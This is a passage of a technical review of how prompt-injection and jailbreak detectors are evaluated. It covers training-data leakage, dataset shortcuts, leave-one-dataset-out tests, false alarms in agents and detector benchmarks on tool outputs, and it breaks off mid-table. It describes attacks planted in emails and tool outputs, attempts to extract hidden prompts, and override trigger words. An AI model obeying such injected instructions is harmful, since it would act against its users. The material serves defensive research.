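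That drop of almost 25 points reflects both less overlap and new attack types. Akhi's results by category let us roughly separate the two. The detector correctly labeled about 95% of the 733 test prompts from categories that were also in the training data. So new wording alone lowered accuracy by about five points, and the attack types missing from training account for the rest. The detector still caught all 323 attacks in the familiar categories. Its only errors there were false alarms on harmless instructions inside documents, such as a request to correct a due date. It flagged 21.5% of these instructions. Overlap had therefore hidden a problem with false alarms but made no difference to detection in these categories. The five points may be an underestimate, because Akhi does not list the 12 task templates among the parts that differ between training and test.

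Researchers have measured the effect more thoroughly for other security classifiers. One common way to identify malware is to turn a program's bytes into a grayscale image and train an image classifier to recognize the program's family or type. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) looked for duplicates in ten benchmarks of this kind and retrained classifiers on seven. They compared a random split with one that kept only one image from each group of near-copies. These are their results for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

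| Benchmark | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, duplicates removed | Drop in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| Virus-MNIST | Not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
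| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 |
| MOTIF | Not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 |

(The overlap figures for Dumpware10, MaleVis and MalNet-Tiny refer to the benchmarks' published splits.)

Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four benchmarks where Larson and Leach consider leakage substantial. The loss on AndroDex was smaller, and tests on two other networks did not clearly confirm it. Malimg and Dumpware10 showed no measurable loss, even though a third of Malimg's test images had a near-copy in training. Malimg is easy enough that a simple classifier gets 98.4% from tiny thumbnails, so near-copies can raise the score only slightly. Developers therefore can't tell from the amount of overlap in a dataset how much it has raised the score, and have to retrain to find out.

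Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Larson and Leach kept the cleaned test set and put the extra copies of training images back into training. On all five benchmarks where accuracy had dropped, restoring the copies changed it by at most 1.3 points. They concluded that the drop came from removing test images that had copies in the training set.

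They also found that developers had been removing duplicates at the wrong stage. Developers need to compare the data in the form the detector receives, but MalNet's creators compared hashes of the application files. Two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate have different hashes but produce the same image. In MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. Text detectors can have the same problem. Akhi's detector reads only the first 256 tokens of a prompt, so two longer prompts that differ only after that point give it the same input.

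SecretBench, a dataset for training detectors of passwords and keys left in source code, has even more duplication. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found that 69.3% of its 97,479 samples were identical to at least one other sample and another 8.7% were near-copies. The 67,523 samples with exact copies contained only 6,837 distinct texts.

Soltaniani and Ghafari trained several models on part of this data and measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. A random forest's score fell from 0.89 to 0.77 when they kept only one of each set of exact copies, and to 0.65 when they tested only on samples without any copy or near-copy. The score of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and 0.77. GraphCodeBERT, a pretrained language model for code, fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and 0.90. It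 is the closest of the three to the DeBERTa models that most prompt-injection detectors use, so those detectors might also lose relatively little. But the experiment doesn't control for the smaller training set left after removing exact copies, and samples that resemble nothing else in the dataset may be harder to classify.

### The audit of PIGuard's training data

The developers of PIGuard, a public detector, have released its training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, from October 2026, Zhuowen Liu searched that data for text from BIPIA, the benchmark on which PIGuard beat the other fourteen detectors in the study. Liu looked for the first 80 characters of each attack string and the first 120 characters of each clean text, ignoring case and spacing. The training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and answers about code), some with attacks and some without.

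| BIPIA attack strings in PIGuard's training data | From BIPIA's training half | From BIPIA's test half |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text tasks | 65 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Attacks on code tasks | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Liu also found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails there, 22% of its clean code texts and 0.3% of its clean tables. The search finds only verbatim copies, so all these figures are lower bounds.

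PIGuard's developers had followed ordinary practice, since BIPIA's makers split its attack strings into a training half and a test half. Liu measured detection at a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs. PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections with attack strings from both halves, and 95.1% with strings from the test half alone. Removing every attack string that PIGuard had trained on therefore lowered detection by only 2.8 points. Liu's explanation is that both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. Some of the emails that carried the new attacks may also have been in PIGuard's training data.

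Akhi found that a detector can score as well on new attack templates as on familiar ones when the same generator produces both. Akhi added 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data, using only some of the generator's introductory phrases, encodings and other parts. The detector then reached 97.6% accuracy on a test whose attacks used only the remaining parts, compared with 97.2% when the attacks reused familiar ones. But it flagged most prompts with unfamiliar encodings, whether or not they were malicious. On a separate set of such prompts, the 24 examples raised detection of malicious prompts from 23.3% to 96.0% and cut the share of harmless prompts labeled correctly from 92.0% to 9.3%.

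A detector can do well on a type of attack missing from its training data if that data includes similar types. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier on types of jailbreak that were left out of its training data. The classifier did almost perfectly on three types of "privilege escalation", because related types remained in training. Its performance fell furthest on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others.

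By contrast, training on an attack's exact words may not help a detector much once the surrounding text changes. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, in 111 short prompts that each paired an instruction with a generic task sentence. Liu placed all 62 instructions in product names in the output of a simulated shop's tools. At the threshold for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine instructions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from having trained on the words, but a large benefit is unlikely.

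Liu also audited Horizon-Labs, the detector that caught the most injections in tool outputs in both of the study's simulated agent environments. It had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five public datasets that supplied this material and found no attack strings or templates from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent.

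## Learning to recognize the dataset instead of the attack

Even after a developer removes every copy and near-copy, the test rows still come from the same sources as the training rows. Suppose the attacks come from a contest to fool an email assistant and the benign texts from a company's email archive. A classifier can then label the rows by the company's standard footer or the contestants' very short subject lines. Such features are dataset shortcuts, which let the classifier predict a row's label from its source dataset without detecting any sign of an attack. They stop working once the detector is in use, because attacks and ordinary email then arrive in the same inbox.

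Medical researchers met this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained networks to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays, using positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Their networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. One shortcut was the marker that labels the left or right side of the body, because its style differed between the collections. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the networks' output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

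### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) tests a classifier on a source it has never seen. Let D₁, …, D_K be the datasets, and let f₋ᵢ be a classifier trained on all of them except Dᵢ. For a metric M, such as accuracy,

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Repeating this for every i takes K training runs and gives one score per dataset. The method is well established in other areas of machine learning. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks, using 18 public datasets with 105,034 texts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. (Fomin merges two of the password datasets for LODO, which leaves 17.)

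Fomin's classifiers are linear probes, which classify text using the internal state of a language model. The main one passes each text through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and records the final layer's 4,096 activations (the numbers it computes) at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability that the text is an attack. Fomin repeated the experiment with one model from Google (Gemma) and two from Alibaba (Qwen).

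| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points, as Fomin reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, which is more than rounding can explain.)

A cross-validation AUC of 0.996 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a classifier recognizes attacks, because a classifier could score highly by recognizing only which dataset each text came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only benign text. Given the dataset sizes and attack shares that Fomin lists, a rule that gave every text the more common label in its dataset would be right 90% of the time. Ranking texts by their dataset's share of attacks would give an AUC of 0.97.

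The sources are also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. That classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features (here 131,072), of which only about 47 are active at once. With the raw activations that the main detector uses, accuracy was 89.1%. The detector could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but these figures don't show that it does, since datasets as different as emails and trivia questions would be easy to tell apart in any case.

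### The gap for each dataset

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which Fomin used to compare accuracy on familiar and left-out datasets. The last column shows 95% margins for sampling error, calculated from the row counts assuming that rows are independent.

| Dataset | Rows in the official test | Accuracy on the official test | Accuracy under LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
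| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 ± 1.0 |
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 ± 0.8 |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 ± 1.3 |
| Enron (company email) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 ± 0.8 |
| deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 ± 8 |
| safeguard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 ± 0.7 |

The two accuracy columns are measured on different examples. The first uses each dataset's official test set, while the LODO column uses the examples in Fomin's benchmark, which caps most datasets at about 10,000. For deepset, the first column uses the 116 test prompts and the LODO column uses the 546 training prompts. Some of each gap could therefore come from one set being harder than the other.

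Sampling error can't explain the gap on Mosscap or the one on jayavibhav. On deepset's 116 prompts, the margin of error is three times the gap, so the result is compatible with no gap or with a gap of ten points. The gap is also small because Fomin's classifier does poorly on deepset's prompts even after training on similar ones. It labels 93 of the 116 correctly, while deepset's own detector labels 115 correctly.

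The jayavibhav result implies that the classifier learned more than how to recognize the dataset. Half of its rows are attacks, so recognizing the dataset alone would give only 50% accuracy. The classifier may have learned, for example, wording that marks an attack in jayavibhav but not elsewhere. Such wording could come from templates, near-copies or the dataset maker's own idea of what counts as an attack. LODO removes all of these advantages at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the result, because choosing the best threshold for jayavibhav would raise F1 by less than one point.

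Datasets with a single label do not account for the whole drop in accuracy. Across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

### Searching for the shortcuts

Fomin then tried to find the features responsible, using a probe that reads the sparse autoencoder's features. These are easier to interpret than raw activations, since many correspond to a recognizable concept such as role-play. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

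rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers normally has a weight of 2.0, but 0.2 when one collection of malicious emails is missing. Its retention is at most 0.1, so nearly all of its weight depends on that collection. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating attacks to indicating benign text, or the reverse.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, shortcuts make up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share changes a good deal with the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

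Of the 14 Llama features, eight are about as active on benign texts as on attacks, so they mostly indicate which dataset a text came from. The other six are clearly more active on attacks and look like real warning signs until a particular dataset is left out. One of them keeps only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. Checking only which features accompany attacks would have missed this dependence in all six.

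A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain type of attack, a feature that correctly recognizes that type will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Because the formula takes the minimum, one such loss is enough to classify the feature as a shortcut.

Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC under LODO on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Other features evidently carry much the same information, and the classifier can use them instead.

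If the information is spread that widely, a remedy has to act on the whole classifier. Fomin tried seven remedies, one on Gemma and six on Llama.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against an opponent that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and benign texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Weight each text by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
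| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight each text by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The last remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on *InjecAgent* by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks.

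DeGrave and colleagues explain why methods of this kind have trouble. Many of them train a model to discard information about the data's source. When source and label coincide perfectly, as in the X-ray collections, this also discards information about the diagnosis. Source and label coincide in 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark.

### How far to trust LODO

LODO can be too pessimistic about a deployed product, because a company trains its product on every dataset it has, often including private ones. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, note that the deployed version of Gate AI learns from internal data that appear in none of their benchmarks. Fomin's classifier flagged 0.8% of Enron's ordinary emails when it had trained on others from the same archive, and 17.4% when it had not. Anyone building an email filter would train it on ordinary email, but without Enron, most of the emails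 left in the training data were attacks from LLMail and BIPIA. LODO therefore probably led the classifier to associate email itself with attacks, a shortcut that the full training set would have discouraged.

The best evidence on whether LODO predicts performance on a truly new source comes from medicine. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, studied four types of classifier that diagnose heart disease from electrical recordings, using 103,438 recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated how well the classifiers would do on a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out a whole source gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

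That variation is large for prompt attacks. Fomin's LODO accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B range from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a set of ordinary instructions, and the probe that caught 98.9% of *InjecAgent*'s attacks with Llama-3.1-8B caught none of them with Qwen-3.5-2B. Goehausen and Sousa's detector likewise scored far below its LODO average on one dataset, which was built around role-play. An average over 17 datasets is therefore a poor guide to any particular deployment. It is also unbiased only if the next source is much like another draw from the same pool, and public attack collections are hardly a random sample of what a company's detector will read.

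Fomin computes the headline AUC by pooling the scores from 17 separately trained classifiers and ranking them together, which can lower the AUC.

The first involves the share of attacks in the training data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied test sets of a single row. Removing a positive row leaves slightly fewer positives to train on, so the model tends to give that row a slightly lower score. Removing a negative row does the opposite. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. LODO removes whole datasets, so the share of attacks shifts more. Leaving out Mosscap lowers the share in Fomin's training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Enron raises it to 52%. However, Fomin's logistic regression gives attacks and benign texts equal total weight in every training run, which should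 cancel most of this effect.

The second is that the classifiers may score on different scales. If one of them gives low scores to everything, its attacks will rank below another's benign texts, even if each ranks its own dataset perfectly. This probably did affect Fomin's result, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), experiments have found a strong downward bias in pooled AUCs, and calculating an AUC for each fold and averaging the results removes it. But an AUC requires both attacks and benign texts, and 11 of Fomin's datasets have only one of these. For the probe on sparse features, the pooled AUC is 0.838, while the average over the mixed datasets is 0.867. The two figures come from slightly different settings, but they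 suggest that pooling could account for a few points of the gap. It can't explain the gaps in accuracy for individual datasets, because those involve no pooling.

LODO can also be too optimistic, because the training data may still include a dataset made in a similar way to the one left out. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifiers caught 71.1% of their harmful requests on average, compared with 44.6% when both were left out. Accuracy fell much less in the other categories, by about one point for jailbreaks and for indirect injections and by 3.7 points for benign text. Exact copies have a similar effect. About 10.5% of the benchmark's texts, all benign, also occur in another dataset, so copies can stay in the training data when one dataset is left out. Fomin expects that removing the copies would widen the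 gap.

DeGrave and colleagues add that a new source can share a shortcut with the old ones. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in both datasets, so even a good result on new hospitals could have depended partly on these clues. Finally, LODO uses fixed texts, and Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

### Surface patterns in other defenses

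Other researchers have changed one feature of a text at a time to see what a defense responds to. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models, each time with one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions, so a text's source completely determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back rows from the same two datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when they had not been trained on those datasets. These losses are much larger than Fomin's, as one would expect from training on two sources instead of 16. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with above 95% accuracy in most cases.

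Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. A question about building a weapon might become one about baking bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes labeled at least 83% of these versions correctly. The probes evidently relied much more on how the harmful datasets phrase a request than on what it asks for.

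In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for three such patterns: position, trigger words and topic. They studied five detectors and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that retrain a language model to resist injections itself.

The evidence is strongest for the attack's position in the prompt. In a typical StruQ or SecAlign training example, the attack comes after the legitimate task. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, it refused 0.5% and 4%. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused 3.5% and 34%, and Mistral refused about 1% and 90%.

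To measure the effect of trigger words, the study compares ordinary benign prompts with 113 benign prompts that contain words common in attacks. Lakera's commercial detector flagged 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words. But the two groups also differ in other ways, so a second experiment, which removes the trigger words from the 113 prompts, is a better test.

| Detector | Flagged with the trigger words | Flagged without them |
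|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms on these prompts and most of Prompt Guard's, but less than a fifth of Lakera's. They make almost no difference to deepset's detector, which flags nearly all of the prompts with or without them. Something else about the prompts must set off Lakera's and deepset's detectors, but the experiment does not show what it is.

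The evidence that unfamiliar topics weaken performance is weak. Li and colleagues report that models with StruQ or SecAlign do worse on exam questions, whose subjects are unlike anything in the defenses' training data, but they did not compare these with questions on familiar subjects. Also, most of the accuracies they give are averages from the experiment with two questions per prompt, so refusals of the second question could explain much of the decline.

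A dataset maker can design against known shortcuts. In Akhi's dataset, both attacks and harmless instructions appear inside a quoted document and after it, and some benign prompts contain words such as "ignore" and "override". A rule based only on the instruction's position correctly labels 54.4% of the prompts with documents, which is close to chance. Akhi's detector still got its perfect score on a random split of this dataset, so removing these two shortcuts was not enough to make the random split a hard test.

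A poor result on new data doesn't always mean that a detector has learned a shortcut, because the new data may involve a different task. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to detect inputs into which an attacker has inserted a prompt, including prompts adapted to avoid detection. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this detector on 600 queries designed to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. It flagged 38.3% of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to a mismatch between the tasks, since many such queries are just requests to see the earlier text and contain no inserted command. The result is a reason not to rely on DataSentinel against prompt leaking, but it is little evidence of how well the detector finds inserted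 prompts.

Fomin's gap is probably also due partly to differences in task, since the 18 datasets don't all define an attack the same way. AdvBench's harmful requests contain no injection. In Fomin's run on the benchmark, ProtectAI's injection detector flagged every attempt to extract a password and none of the harmful requests.

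## From a balanced test set to live traffic: false alarms, thresholds and unfamiliar inputs

More than half of deepset's 116 test prompts are attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. In a million inputs, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

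If a share π of all inputs are attacks, the detector's precision is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This detector's precision is 99% on a test set that is half attacks, but 0.98% in the example. For half of its alarms there to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to show a rate that low.

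*PIDS-Bench* gives figures for a DeBERTa-v3 detector with an F1 of 98.8% on the benchmark's ordinary test set. The detector's precision would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000.

The rate of one attack in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between applications. Precision depends heavily on this rate, but the number of false alarms hardly does. At an FPR of 1%, a million inputs produce about 10,000 false alarms whether they contain ten attacks or a thousand. The application will therefore reject about 10,000 legitimate requests if it blocks everything the detector flags, or employees will have to read that many harmless texts if they review the alarms instead.

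### False alarms in agents

An agent gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm during a single task. If the detector screens n benign tool outputs, each with a false-positive rate f, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 20, this is 18%, so an application that stops whenever the detector flags something would block almost one harmless task in five. The share is lower if the errors cluster in certain tasks, falling to 1% in the extreme case where the detector flags either all of a task's outputs or none. If errors are independent, blocking no more than 1% of harmless tasks requires an FPR of about 0.05% per output, and showing that takes about 6,000 benign outputs without a false alarm.

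Long documents cause the same problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so an FPR of 1% per window would become 98% per document if errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because the windows start about five words apart and likely overlap. But the detector's FPR at the default threshold still rose with document length, even though its AUC was 0.998 at 2,000 words.

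### Detection at a low false-positive rate

Accuracy says little when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it gives most of its weight to thresholds nobody would use. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes, so AUC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up one hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no attacks at FPRs below 1% and every attack at higher FPRs would have an AUC of 0.99.

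Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, applied this argument to prompt-injection detectors. They reasoned that benign inputs far outnumber attacks, especially if a model provider screens all its traffic, because chatbot users have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversations. They concluded that developers should fix a low FPR and report the TPR at that rate. They built a benchmark of chatbot conversations and application prompts, trained several detectors on one part of it, and compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 texts from the other part.

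| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield, built on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, built on DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The two smaller versions of PromptShield have almost the same AUC, but at an FPR of 1% one catches 71% of attacks and the other 43%. Prompt Guard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1% and more at 0.1%. So the choice of FPR also matters, and it should be based on how many false alarms the application can tolerate.

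PromptShield's lead over the older detectors is partly due to training on data from the same benchmark. The training and test data used the same techniques for building injections, although with different wording and different source datasets. Changing the test data can greatly change a detector's score. Prompt Guard's TPR at an FPR of 1% was 12.8% here, compared with the 71% Meta had reported on its own data. In the example with a million inputs, even the best version of PromptShield, set to an FPR of 0.1%, would raise about 65 true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

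An average over all attacks can also hide a type the detector almost always misses. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, across four models and twelve jailbreak families. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal states with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 3, it had an AUC of 0.918 on one jailbreak family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts at a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of that family's prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

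Such a jump can happen when many attacks have nearly the same score. The 500 prompts in this family all make the same request and differ mainly in an added suffix. But detection rates were still low when Tehabsim and colleagues combined the suffixes with 850 different requests. At an FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families, although the average AUC was as high as 0.962.

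### Benign text that resembles an attack

Over-defense means flagging benign text because it superficially resembles an attack, as some detectors did when text contained the trigger words that Li and colleagues studied. *PIDS-Bench* measures it with 1,472 benign prompts about subjects such as system prompts and security. It takes 872 of them from three public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen by topic without looking at any detector's output, and adds 600 of its own, written to be difficult. In an audit of 200 prompts, one annotator judged 197 to be benign, and a second annotator, working blind, agreed on all but one.

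They trained three kinds of detector on the benchmark's main dataset and ran them at a threshold of 0.5. The figures for the two neural networks are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | FPR, ordinary benign prompts | FPR, public security prompts | FPR, specially written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
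| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 96.6% | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

The detector with the best F1 flagged almost a third of the public security prompts, and DistilBERT flagged nearly half. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the prompts that assign the model a role or tell it to run something, and 25% of the rest. Among public detectors run on the same 872 prompts, ProtectAI's flagged 8.3% and another DeBERTa detector flagged 82.5%.

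Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because DeBERTa-v3 gives many of these prompts very high scores. In one run, about a third of all the security prompts scored above 0.9. No threshold the developers tried, from 0 to 1, gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 95% and an FPR of at most 10% on the public security prompts. With F1 held at 95% or more, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-frequency model. This result depends partly on the F1 requirement. DistilBERT's FPR can fall below 10% on all the security prompts together if its developer accepts catching 79% of attacks, although finding that threshold requires the test prompts' labels.

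More training data helped only with prompts like the added ones. The developers retrained the networks with 419 extra benign prompts in the style of the specially written ones. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though with only five runs the second drop could be chance. If the developers had tested only on their own prompts, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. They did not try adding prompts from the public collections, which might work better.

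As the developers say, none of these rates estimates the FPR on ordinary traffic. All the prompts are about security or related subjects, so an application's overall FPR depends on how often its users write about those subjects. With DeBERTa-v3's rates of 1.2% and 31.4%, the overall FPR would be about 1.5% if one benign prompt in 100 were of this kind, and 7.3% if one in five were. A recipe assistant might be near the first figure, and a help desk for security engineers could exceed the second.

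### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Detectors used with agents read text that looks quite different from a chat message. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs from two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

Both benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu first ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks in the environment, so every recorded tool output was benign. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labeled an output as injected if it had changed. Liu compared outputs instead of searching for the attack text because AgentDojo wraps long lines when it formats an output, so an exact search would miss some attacks and label those outputs benign.

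These are the results for seven of the detectors. The first two columns of percentages use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's benign outputs. The last three columns give the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | Trained on agent data | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | Benign AgentDojo tasks blocked | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
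|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | No | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | No | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | No | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | No | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | Yes | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | Unknown | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

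PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA inputs, is the best detector on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20% of the benign outputs. It gives one of these, a short message confirming that a password has been updated, the maximum score of 1.00.

ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of benign outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench, compared with 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 0.5% of web pages. A developer who measured false alarms only on prose would not have expected such high rates. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so independent errors at a rate of 30.1% would block about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu found. PIGuard's false alarms cluster more in the same tasks, so it blocks 59.8% of tasks rather than the roughly 70% that independent errors would block.

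Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmarks compared | Ranking by | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
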